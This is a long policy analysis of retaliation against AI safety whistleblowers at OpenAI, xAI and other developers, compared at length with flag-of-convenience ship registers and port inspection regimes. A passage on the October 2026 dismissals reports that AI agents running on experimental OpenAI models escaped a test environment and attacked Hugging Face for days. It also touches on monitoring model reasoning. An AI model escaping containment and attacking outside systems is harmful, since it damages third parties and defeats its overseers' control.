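OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had worked on its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI #8*, the details come from a podcast interview Aschenbrenner gave that June. He said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and the company reprimanded him.

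OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner over a different document, a set of ideas on preparing for advanced AI that he had shared with three outside researchers. He said colleagues often sought feedback this way and that he had removed anything sensitive, but the company considered part of the document confidential. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI told him the security memo was a major reason for dismissing him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI said the concerns he raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his departure. He doesn't appear to have sued, so no court has examined either account.

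In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode". Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI gave "sexual discrimination against a male employee" as the reason, an allegation she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to her concerns. They add that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation. That is probably right, although it is equally hard for anyone outside the company to show that it wasn't.

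A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI has sued in California, alleging that the company dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. This is only his account, but a lawsuit can force an employer to produce documents and answer questions under oath.

### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

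The most prominent case followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate independently. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

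On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, denying misconduct and warning that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not publicly described the violations.

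The three say they were given different reasons. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that he was told only orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working on a commitment among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning comprehensible to human monitors. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by campaigners for whistleblowers and a former AI company employee, reports Balesni as saying OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers said in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

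Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department never did. According to Koch, Wang also says she opened one of the executive's emails by accident and reported it within minutes.

All three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source of a September article in The Information about how hard it was to monitor the company's new Astra model. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

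The researchers worried mainly that OpenAI might lose the ability to monitor its most capable models and might restrict outside auditors. They feared the company would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The public letter came after the dismissals, so it can't have caused them. Any reprisal must have been for something the researchers said or did earlier, and the public knows very little about that.

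On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups. According to Constantin, the Democrats pointed to two employees who had told executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

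The representatives asked for answers by 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer. No reply from OpenAI, and no complaint or lawsuit by the three researchers, appears to have become public. The California Attorney General has sued OpenAI over the attack itself, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Since he blames the attack on the company's internal culture, the case could reveal how managers treated warnings. But he is suing on behalf of the public, and a victory would not decide whether OpenAI wronged the three researchers.

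### Why motive is hard to prove

OpenAI and Korbak could both be sincere. The company may have believed that he told METR things its rules didn't allow, while he believed that telling METR such things was his job. Or he may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked had he been less troublesome. Aschenbrenner alleges something similar in his own case, saying that he was dismissed rather than warned because of his memo.

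The best test would be to compare Wang's dismissal with how OpenAI treated other employees who accidentally opened an executive's email. The dismissal would look like a pretext if they normally received a security reminder, and the company's explanation would be much more convincing if they were normally dismissed. But OpenAI holds the personnel records needed for this comparison, and outsiders see only the dismissals that become news.

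A dismissal soon after a warning is weaker evidence of retaliation for a safety researcher than for most employees, because safety researchers give warnings so often that almost any dismissal will closely follow one. The lack of a written reason is somewhat stronger evidence against OpenAI, because an employer that gives its reasons only orally can change them later, and the employee can't easily prove the change. OpenAI may have ordinary reasons for giving the public few details, such as protecting former employees' privacy or avoiding a defamation claim.

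The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. People use them to hide leaks, but also to keep private conversations private, and nobody can check which after the messages are gone. If OpenAI had a rule against using them for work, using them could be a breach even if they contained nothing confidential. An AI insider who wants to be able to defend themselves later is probably better off keeping a record.

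Even if Korbak could prove that OpenAI dismissed him for talking to METR, he might not win under SB 53, because the law protects reports only to certain recipients and METR, a private organisation, is not one of them. His case would be stronger if he had raised the same danger with a manager and could link his dismissal to that. So the person a company appoints to talk to its auditor can be more exposed than a colleague who never speaks to outsiders. A company could easily remove much of this risk by telling its contact in writing what they may share and letting the auditor see those instructions.

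### What the companies promise

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements. In it, OpenAI forbids retaliation for good-faith reports, describes an anonymous hotline, and tells staff that confidentiality agreements do not stop them from going to government agencies. The policy was already in place when OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, but it could not settle that dispute because OpenAI denies retaliating.

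Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use such terms in a way that would discourage people from speaking publicly about safety. It also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. These promises meet the first demand of the "Right to Warn" letter and part of the second, but the reporting channel is less useful for dangers that the policy overlooks.

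Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, forbids retaliation in its general code of conduct and runs a helpline for staff. It has been slower to change its contracts, and existing ones still contain the lifelong non-disparagement clause that its researchers in Britain protested against. xAI wrote in its 2025 risk management framework that employees have whistleblower protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Those protections cover a narrower range of disclosures than the concerns about bias and safety that its former engineer says he raised internally.

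The weakness of all these policies is that the employer writes the rules, investigates the report and decides whether its own managers retaliated. SB 53 now requires the largest frontier developers to give staff who handle catastrophic risk an anonymous internal reporting channel, but the people who run it still work for the company.

An internal report is more useful if it goes to somebody independent of the product launch, but few companies have committed to that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The median score for having an executive dedicated to managing risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in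 detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues scored only documents, and they acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from what it writes. They did not set out to grade whistleblowing policies. Still, an employee at a company with neither a risk executive nor an internal auditor may have nobody to tell except the managers who want to release the model.

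In late September 2026 the White House tried to add an industry-wide promise, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the resulting *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. According to Koch, one of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Altman had said earlier that month that giving evaluators employee-like access was "a great idea". News of the three dismissals came within days of the signing.

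Koch treats the dismissals as proof that self-policing fails, but the known facts don't establish that, since OpenAI may have had good grounds. The dismissals do expose a gap in the commitment. It covers working with an auditor but not protecting the employees who talk to that auditor, so the company remains free to decide later that they said too much. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but an employee can't enforce a moral obligation in court. Staff would benefit more if the companies wrote the same promise into employment contracts and added a rule that nobody may be punished for answering an auditor's questions truthfully.

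### Resignations and hidden cases

Many of the best-known critics of AI companies left by choice. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and said that the company had starved the team of resources and broken its public promises of computing power, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what the economic research team could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. In a single week of February 2026, at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, warned in a two-page letter that "the world is in peril".

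These resignations are evidence that some insiders are worried, but not that their employers punished them. A resignation can still involve a reprisal, because a manager can make a job so unpleasant that the employee leaves, and a person who resigns can face a threat to their equity, as Kokotajlo did. But counting every protest resignation as a reprisal would exaggerate how common reprisals are.

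Public cases probably undercount reprisals more than they overcount them, because the most effective reprisals never become public. OpenAI's exit agreement banned any mention of the agreement itself, so the case of anyone who signed and obeyed it stayed out of the public record. The terms became public because a few people refused to sign or spoke despite having signed. An engineer whose visa depends on the job, or who needs the equity to pay for a house, is less likely to do that than someone with savings and friends in journalism. Others may settle a claim and agree not to discuss it.

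The known cases can't show how common reprisals are or which company is the worst. OpenAI may be prominent among them because it treats its critics worse than other developers do, because journalists watch it more closely, or because its staff are more willing to talk. The cases are also somewhat biased against employers. A person dismissed for a good reason may sincerely believe, or find it convenient to say, that it was for speaking up, and the company may be unable to respond without revealing private information. In shipping, inspectors board vessels and check wage records even when nobody has complained, so they find some of the crews who were afraid to complain. No official routinely reads AI companies' severance agreements or checks why their safety researchers left.

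## Choosing a lenient state: ship registers and AI companies

A shipowner who dislikes one state's rules can put the ship under another state's flag. The Greek company that employs the engineer from Manila could move its ship from Panama's register to Liberia's within days and keep the same route and crew. AI companies can move some parts of their business almost as easily, but few of those moves affect an AI insider's rights.

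### How a ship changes flag

Flags of convenience date from the years after a 1915 US law on seafarers' hours and wages, according to Hakai Magazine's *How the Shipping Industry Sails through Legal Loopholes*. *Flag Choice Behaviour in the World Merchant Fleet*, by Luo, Fan and Li, reports that the share of ships flying the flag of a country other than their owner's or operator's rose from 21.6 per cent in the 1970s to 67 per cent in 2008.

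To change flag, an owner first applies to the new register, which may turn the ship down. The Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Vessel Registration and Instrument Recording* (2023) sets an age limit of 20 years, though the register can waive it. A recognised classification society, a private body that surveys ships against technical standards, must also have approved the ship. Owners can apply by email, but must send in a recent survey report if the ship is aged 15 or more.

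The owner must also leave the old register, because international law allows a ship only one flag at a time. A bank that holds a mortgage on the ship will normally have to agree to the move, and the new register will record the mortgage. The fees for leaving are low. International Registries, Inc., the private company that runs the Marshall Islands register, charges $250 for a 90-day permission to transfer, $250 for a certificate of deletion and $500 for a certificate of cancellation. Joining the new register costs more, once its fees, the surveys and the lawyers are paid for.

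The new register then issues a provisional certificate, and the ship can keep trading. The Liberian Registry advertises a same-day response and "instant registration" on its *Vessel Registration* page, and Liberia gives the provisional certificate the same legal status as a permanent one. The ship also needs a new labour certificate. Under the MLC, the new flag state may issue an interim one, valid for up to six months, after a less thorough check than a full certificate requires.

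When a ship changes flag, the crew may stay the same, but a different government takes on the flag state's duties towards them. The owner may also be free to hire a cheaper crew. The US register requires American officers and a crew that is at least 75 per cent American, according to Luo and colleagues, while Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have no nationality requirement.

### Why a register may be lenient

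A register earns fees from each ship and spends money on inspections. Some owners will move to another state's register if it enforces its rules strictly, while most of the harm from lax enforcement falls on foreign crews and other countries' coasts. *Flag State Audit 2003* (Winchester and Alderton, 2003) assesses how well 37 flags regulate their ships. Announcing the results, Winchester said, "In this market for flags, the profit motive and effective regulation compete."

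Owners respond to price, although less than one might expect. Luo and colleagues estimated that if Panama raised its registration fee by 1 per cent, owners would be about 0.55 per cent less likely to choose it. For some of the smallest registers in the study, the drop was about 0.86 per cent. Small registers therefore have less room to raise fees to pay for inspectors.

A register also has a reason to be strict. Port inspectors pay more attention to ships flying flags with bad records, and a good owner doesn't want to be delayed because of other ships' records. Researchers disagree about whether this outweighs the attraction of leniency.

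### The largest registers and the worst ones

At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million tonnes (about 18 per cent of the world fleet's capacity), those in Panama 350 million (about 14 per cent) and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million (about 13 per cent), according to *Maritime and other transport*, from the United Nations trade body UNCTAD. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping institute ISL, puts the share of the ten largest open registries at 55 per cent. Greek owners control more capacity than those of any other country, but ISL counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

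Open registers vary a lot in quality. Winchester and Alderton rated flags on their capacity to regulate, including labour standards. They put Britain, Norway and the Netherlands in the top band, and the Isle of Man, Hong Kong and Singapore in the next. They rated Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands "modest", and Cambodia and St Vincent and the Grenadines "poor". Winchester said the newest registers took ships that even Panama and Liberia considered too risky.

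Those ratings are more than 20 years old, and the large open registries now do well on some measures. The shipowners' association ICS checks each flag against 19 indicators, such as its record in port inspections and the treaties it has ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama each had at most one negative result. But ICS represents the registers' customers, and a state can ratify a treaty without enforcing it.

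Some registers are fake. Fraudsters issue certificates in the name of a state that never authorised them, and a ship with such a certificate has no flag state to protect its crew. According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the International Maritime Organization is preparing guidelines on registration, partly to deal with this fraud, but they will not be mandatory.

### Do owners change flag to escape the rules?

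Some shipowners probably do change flag or classification society to avoid inspections. Port inspectors consider both when choosing which ships to board, so changing either may help an owner avoid them. *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011) used six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships. It found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and classification society, and that ships that had changed before were more likely to do so again. This fits the idea that owners are avoiding inspectors but doesn't prove it, because owners may also be keener to sell a ship in bad condition, and a new owner often brings a new flag.

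US authorities expelled the bulk carrier *Pan Jasmine*, then under Panama's flag, in 2021 after inspectors in New Orleans found wood-boring insects in its packing timber. Within months it had a new name, *Ethra Gold*, and a new flag, which looks suspicious. A ship keeps the same identification number for life and inspectors can look up its history, so Global Financial Integrity, a research group that works on illicit finance, goes a little too far when it says the change effectively wiped the ship's record clean. But a new flag can still make a ship look less risky to inspectors deciding which ones to board.

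Most owners who use foreign flags are not hiding a bad ship. Luo and colleagues studied the flags of 48,477 ships, using data from around 2009. Companies in traditional maritime countries tended to put their better ships under foreign flags, judging by which classification societies had approved them. Companies in open-registry countries tended to put their worse ships under foreign flags, but they operated less than 14 per cent of the ships. The companies in traditional maritime countries preferred flags with weaker enforcement but avoided flags with many ship losses. The study's comparison of lax and stricter open registries deserves less weight, because Luo and colleagues counted Cambodia among the stricter ones.

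The economist Vuillemey finds that avoiding responsibility is a dominant motive for how shipping companies now organise themselves. They put each ship into a separate subsidiary, which can leave claimants with no asset to pursue except that ship. They also use special flags for a ship's last voyage to be scrapped.

### A race to the bottom, or to the middle

If owners prefer lenient states, registers might compete by becoming ever more lenient. In *Flag states and safety* (2002), Alderton and Winchester tested part of this claim using 3,194 accidents to cargo ships between 1997 and 1999. They divided each flag's accidents by the size of its fleet and averaged the rate over the three years. Flags of convenience had higher accident rates than other registers, and the newer, faster-growing ones were the most likely to have bad records. Alderton and Winchester blamed this on the registers being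 run largely for profit. In *Globalisation and de-regulation in the maritime industry* (2002), they argue that the system has also seriously harmed crews, as owners look for cheaper labour in developing countries.

The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), the unions' global body, sponsored the accident research, and Alderton and Winchester used its list of flags of convenience. The ITF has long campaigned against such flags, which is a reason to treat the result with care but not to dismiss it, since the accident records came from Lloyd's. The bigger limitations are that ships under different flags also differ in age and type, and that an accident rate is weak evidence of whether the crew gets paid.

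DeSombre (2006), in *Flagging Standards*, argues that competition between ship registers leads to middling standards rather than the lowest ones. Lax rules save an owner money, but the saving is worth little if others shut out low-standard ships. Registers that wanted to keep good customers therefore had a reason to raise their standards.

Each argument can be right about a different kind of register. A large register has many good owners to lose, so outside pressure can improve it. A new register with almost no ships has little to lose and can make money from owners that other registers reject. The average flag can therefore improve while the worst flags remain very bad, and the worst employers are the most likely to look for those flags.

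### What complaints, detentions and abandoned crews show

An owner abandons a crew by failing to pay them, supply them or get them home. The number of abandoned ships rose by 136 per cent in 2024, according to ITF figures reported by IHRB. The flags with the most cases were Panama with 43, Palau with 37, Tanzania with 30 and Comoros with 29. The order of these flags, which IHRB calls the worst-performing, is misleading because Panama has far more ships. ISL counts just over 7,200 ships under Panama's flag, so about six were abandoned per 1,000. Palau's rate is much higher, because its register is far smaller than the 6,200 or so ships it would need to match Panama's rate. Liberia has about 5,400 ships and isn't among the four.

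Even a correct rate wouldn't show that the flag caused the abandonment. An owner close to bankruptcy may choose a flag because it is cheap, and might have abandoned the crew under any other flag. The flag still matters to the crew once they are abandoned, because they need a government that will act.

For 2025, the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) publishes each main flag's share of complaints and its complaints relative to port arrivals. The complaint numbers in the table are calculated from those shares, and the detention rates come from AMSA's *2025 Annual Inspections Report*.

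| Flag | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 arrivals | Inspections | Share of inspections ending in detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isle of Man | 5 | 11 | 52 | 3.8% |
| Bahamas | 15 | 8 | 111 | 1.8% |
| Greece | 3 | 8 | 56 | 1.8% |
| Liberia | 38 | 8 | 500 | 4.0% |
| Marshall Islands | 22 | 6 | 372 | 4.6% |
| Panama | 25 | 5 | 498 | 5.6% |
| Hong Kong | 2 | 1 | 259 | 3.5% |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 67 | 7.5% |
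| All foreign flags | – | – | 2,768 | 4.8% |

AMSA's inspection results give little support to its suggestion that the five flags with the highest complaint rates may carry a higher risk. All five had fewer detentions than average, while Japan had one of the lowest complaint rates and an above-average detention rate. The Isle of Man had the highest complaint rate, but this was based on only five complaints, and with three it would have ranked below Liberia. Its crews may also complain more because they know their rights or are less afraid of the consequences.

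The detention rates are also inconclusive. Only 12 of the 133 detentions involved breaches of the MLC. The most common serious faults concerned safety management, watertightness and lifesaving equipment, which can all be in order on a ship whose sailors are unpaid. Rates for a single year are unreliable too. Britain had the highest detention rate in 2025 of any flag with at least ten inspections, 13 per cent, but that was three detentions in 23 inspections.

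Between 2023 and 2025, about 6.3 per cent of the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's inspections of Liberian ships and 6.6 per cent of those of Panamanian ships ended in detention, against an average of about 5.6 per cent. For the Netherlands, which Winchester and Alderton had put in their top band, the figure was 12.5 per cent, though some of that may be due to the kinds of ship that sail to Australia under the Dutch flag. On these figures, the two biggest open registries are slightly worse than average in Australian ports, and a flag's good reputation does not guarantee that a ship meets the required standards.

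The same caution applies to AI companies. If staff at one developer make many reports and staff at another make none, the second company may be safer, or its staff may be more afraid to report.

### What an AI company can move

An AI company can incorporate in one state, employ people through a subsidiary in another and sell in a third, whereas a shipowner makes a single choice of flag. The table shows what the company would give up with each move and how the move would affect someone like the London researcher or a tester in San Francisco.

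| What moves | Cost to the company | Effect on the insider's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Low | Usually small |
| Law named in the employment contract | Very low | Small in California, Britain and the EU |
| Place and form of arbitration | Very low | Can be significant in the United States |
| Employing company | Low | Small for most employees, large for anyone hired as a contractor instead |
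| Staff | High for existing teams, low for new posts | Large |
| Computing | High | Almost none |
| Sales | High | No change in employment rights, but a regulator loses power over the company |

A company's place of incorporation looks most like a ship's flag, and companies do change it. Tesla's shareholders voted in 2024 to move its legal home from Delaware to Texas, which did not require moving any factories. If a frontier AI developer did the same, the employment law of the place where its staff work would still cover them. The move could affect their shares more, because the law of the place of incorporation governs many disputes about shares. Daniel Kokotajlo's case at OpenAI showed that shares can be most of what an insider stands to lose.

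A company can also write a foreign law into the employment contract, but this has limited effect. Britain's Employment Rights Act applies whichever law governs the contract. Under EU rules, the parties' choice of law can't take away the basic protections of the country where the employee normally works. California lets most employees who live and work there cancel a clause that would deprive them of the state's protection or move their dispute out of state, unless their own lawyer helped to negotiate it.

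Arbitration is a greater concern because US employers can generally require staff to take employment disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The arbitrator is supposed to apply the same whistleblower law, but the hearing is usually private, and an insider may get fewer of the company's documents. In Britain, an employer can't normally use an arbitration clause to keep a whistleblowing claim out of the employment tribunal.

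### Subsidiaries, contractors and new offices

The shipping companies Vuillemey describes put each ship in its own subsidiary, and an AI developer could do something similar with its safety testers. It could employ them through a small company with few assets, so that a tester who won a large award might have trouble collecting it. In California, the small company might also argue that SB 53 restrains only the developer that trained the model. No frontier developer is known to have tried either tactic, and a court might well reject both.

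Independent contractors are a more immediate problem, because developers already use them and California's whistleblower laws don't cover them. A developer that gives its most sensitive tests to genuine contractors ends up with fewer protected witnesses, even if it hired them for an ordinary reason, such as needing a biologist for only two weeks. Developers can't simply relabel employees as contractors, since California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise.

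Moving the staff themselves would affect their legal protection the most, because whistleblower protection mostly follows the place of work. If the company closed its London team and hired the same people in a country with no whistleblower law, they would probably lose their British rights over anything that happened in the new job. But the company would lose staff, because experienced AI researchers can find other employers and many would rather resign than move their families.

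Opening new posts abroad is much easier than moving existing ones. A company could put its next team of evaluators in a country with weak protection, and probably nobody would protest, because nobody would lose a right they already had. No frontier developer appears to have chosen an office for this reason, and salaries, visas and the supply of researchers probably matter far more. Still, a company could unintentionally end up with many of its best-informed insiders in countries with weak protection.

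### Threats to leave

Computing and sales are harder to move. A large data centre takes a lot of money and electricity, and building it abroad doesn't change the rights of a tester who stays in London. A company that leaves a market gives up its customers there. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and later that year it announced an office in Dublin.

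Withholding one product from a market costs a company less than leaving that market entirely. In 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU a version of its Llama model that could handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A developer could respond to a strict law in the same way, but its staff in Europe would keep their employment rights.

Companies can also threaten to leave their home state. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if opposition there blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Neither that dispute nor Altman's remark about Europe concerned whistleblowers. Both cases suggest that companies talk about leaving much more often than they leave, although a threat may influence lawmakers even if the company never carries it out.

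### Relying on the company's home state

Suppose a law protected AI insiders only through the state where their company has its headquarters. Everyone who worked for a Californian developer would have the same rights, whether in San Francisco, London or Bengaluru. That would improve on the present arrangement, in which three colleagues who report the same danger can have three different levels of protection. The rights would also come from the state with the most direct power over the managers who decide what to release.

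Letting the company choose the state is a problem. Shipowners with the worst ships have the most to gain from a lenient flag, just as an AI company that wanted to punish its critics would have the most to gain from a lenient home state. The damage could also be more concentrated in AI than in shipping. Tens of thousands of merchant ships are at sea, so one bad register covers a small part of the world's crews. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so one company's move to a lenient state could remove protection from a large share of the people who understand the risks.

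California taxes AI companies and their highly paid staff rather than relying on registration fees, and losing one developer would cost it far more than Panama loses when one ship leaves. But a developer can't move as easily as a ship can change registers. So far California has not behaved like a lax register. It passed SB 53 while most frontier developers had their headquarters there, although late amendments cut the number of people the law protects. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, so a company would gain less by moving to either.

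Home-state protection would be a useful addition to protection at the workplace, but a poor replacement for it. Legislators would have to say explicitly that it covers staff abroad, because American courts otherwise presume it doesn't. The London researcher could then still sue the subsidiary in Britain for dismissal, and could also sue the parent in California if it cancelled the researcher's shares. If the parent later moved to a more lenient state, its London staff might lose the Californian protection in future disputes, but would keep the British protection.

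## Port inspection and the power of states where AI is sold

A shipowner who registers a ship under a lenient flag must still send it into other countries' ports, where inspectors answer to governments the owner did not choose. A state where AI companies sell their models could similarly protect insiders by banning sales by any company that punishes people for reporting dangers. The case for this depends partly on how much port inspection has helped crews.

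### How an inspection works

Suppose the engineer from Manila arrives in Newcastle, New South Wales, on the Panama-flagged ship. An inspector might not board it. Foreign ships generally become eligible for inspection every six months, and in 2025 AMSA inspected 42 per cent of the eligible ones. It chooses ships using a risk score that combines the estimated chance of an accident with the estimated chance that an inspection will end in detention.

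An inspector who does come aboard begins with the paperwork. The ship should carry a maritime labour certificate from its flag state, with a declaration attached that lists the national rules on crew conditions and the shipowner's measures for keeping to them. The inspector has to accept these documents as evidence that the ship complies, unless one of four grounds in the ILO text justifies a closer look:

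- the documents are missing, invalid or false
- there are clear grounds for believing that conditions on board breach the Convention
- the inspector has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship changed flag "for the purpose of avoiding compliance with this Convention"
- someone has complained about particular conditions on board

The inspector must inspect more closely if the suspected conditions could clearly endanger the crew or amount to a serious breach. An inspection prompted by a complaint normally covers only the matters the complaint raises. Otherwise the inspector checks a list that includes wages, hours of rest, food, accommodation and medical care.

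An inspector can rarely prove why an owner changed a ship's flag, but needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion, such as a change soon after a detention. The only consequence is a fuller inspection, which delays an innocent owner by a few hours.

When inspectors find a breach, they record a deficiency and give the master a deadline for correcting it. If the deficiency is significant, they must also tell the shipowners' and seafarers' organisations in the port state, and they may warn the next port. They must detain the ship if conditions are clearly hazardous to the crew, or if the breach is serious or repeated. Under the ILO's guidance, employing one under-age person is serious enough to justify detention, while it might take several defects in food or accommodation. The inspector must notify the flag state and, if possible, invite it to send a representative. A port state that detains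 a ship without good reason must compensate the owner, but the owner has to prove the case.

### Ships from states outside the treaty

An owner can't avoid these inspections by registering a ship in a state outside the treaty, because Article V requires that ships from such states "do not receive more favourable treatment" than others. Such a ship may even find inspection harder, because it has no certificate that the inspector must accept.

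EMSA's *Live broadcast training on the Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* (2020), a paper from the EU's maritime safety agency, credits this rule with prompting new ratifications. That is plausible, because shipowners can't escape inspection by using a register outside the treaty and may face delays if they do. AMSA now counts 112 ratifications, up from 97 in June 2020. But governments also ratify under pressure from unions, shipowners and neighbouring states, and nobody seems to have separated these causes. The rule also guarantees only equal treatment within a port, so if a port hardly ever inspects ships, those from inside and outside the treaty are equally free to break the treaty's requirements.

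### How ports share what they find

Maritime authorities share inspection results through nine regional agreements, because inspectors would achieve little if each port had to discover a bad ship for itself. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding has 27 active members, nearly all European, and suspended Russia in May 2022. The Tokyo Memorandum has 22 members around the Pacific. An inspector in one member's port can look up what inspectors in the others found. Links between regions are less reliable. The Tokyo group keeps its database in Moscow, and its connection to the Paris database is suspended.

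The Paris group ranks flags on white, grey and black lists. It treats a detention rate of 7 per cent as the most it will tolerate, and then allows for luck. If inspectors have examined a flag's ships N times in three years, the flag goes on the black list when its detentions exceed

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

To reach the white list, a flag's detentions must be below 7 per cent of its inspections by a similar margin. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Tanzania had 59 detentions in 205 inspections between 2023 and 2025, well over its black-list limit of 21. Panama had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections. This put it on the white list, where its limit was about 369, even though its detention rate of 5.9 per cent is well above the regional average of about 4 per cent. The lists are therefore good at identifying terrible flags but poor at distinguishing good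 ones from mediocre ones. They also count detentions of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with labour.

A company can change a ship's flag in days, so it makes sense to rate companies as well as flags. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* describes a trial of public lists of the best and worst shipping companies, which the group agreed to publish every quarter from January 2026. Cargo owners can use these lists to avoid a bad operator whatever flags it uses.

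The table gives the latest annual figures. Australia belongs to the Tokyo group, so its inspections count in both columns.

| 2025 | Paris region | Tokyo region | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 | 2,768 |
| Detentions | 688 | 1,255 | 133 |
| Detention rate | 4.18% | 3.53% | 4.8% |
| Labour breaches as a share of all deficiencies | 21% | 10% | 16% |

The three labour shares are not strictly comparable, because the authorities categorise deficiencies differently. All are substantial, but few labour breaches keep a ship in port. In Australia, labour conditions accounted for only 11 of the 187 deficiencies serious enough to justify detention, or 6 per cent. During the Paris group's three-month campaign on wages and employment agreements in autumn 2024, inspectors detained 30 of 3,863 ships, or 0.78 per cent, on those grounds.

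The Paris MoU takes the campaign's results as a sign of good compliance. That may be right, but an inspector who checks only the company's wage records may not notice when they are false, as they were on the *Seacon Yokohama*.

### Does inspection make ships better?

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff's *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008) analysed about 4,000 inspections by the Swedish authorities between 1996 and 2001. The number of deficiencies reported fell by 63 per cent from one inspection of a ship to the next, so owners evidently repair much of what inspectors find.

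The true effect is probably smaller. Inspectors tend to pick ships that look bad, and a ship in unusually poor condition on one visit will often be closer to its normal condition on the next, even without an inspection. An owner who expects another Swedish inspection may also send the ship elsewhere, which removes it from the data. The inspections took place years before the MLC existed and mostly concerned equipment. A repair to a fire door lasts for a while, but a shipowner can stop paying wages again the following month.

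Accidents are a better measure of safety than deficiencies because they don't depend on what an inspector notices. Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011), in *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, used data on more than half a million ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007, along with inspections by the American and Australian authorities and by private bodies that vet ships for cargo owners. They estimated how much an inspection lowered the risk that a ship would later become a total loss. An official inspection saved about $70,000 to $190,000 on average, but the median was only $20,000 to $45,000, because a few inspections of very risky ships saved far more than the rest. These estimates come from a statistical model rather than an experiment, so they depend on how well the model accounts for the way inspectors choose ships.

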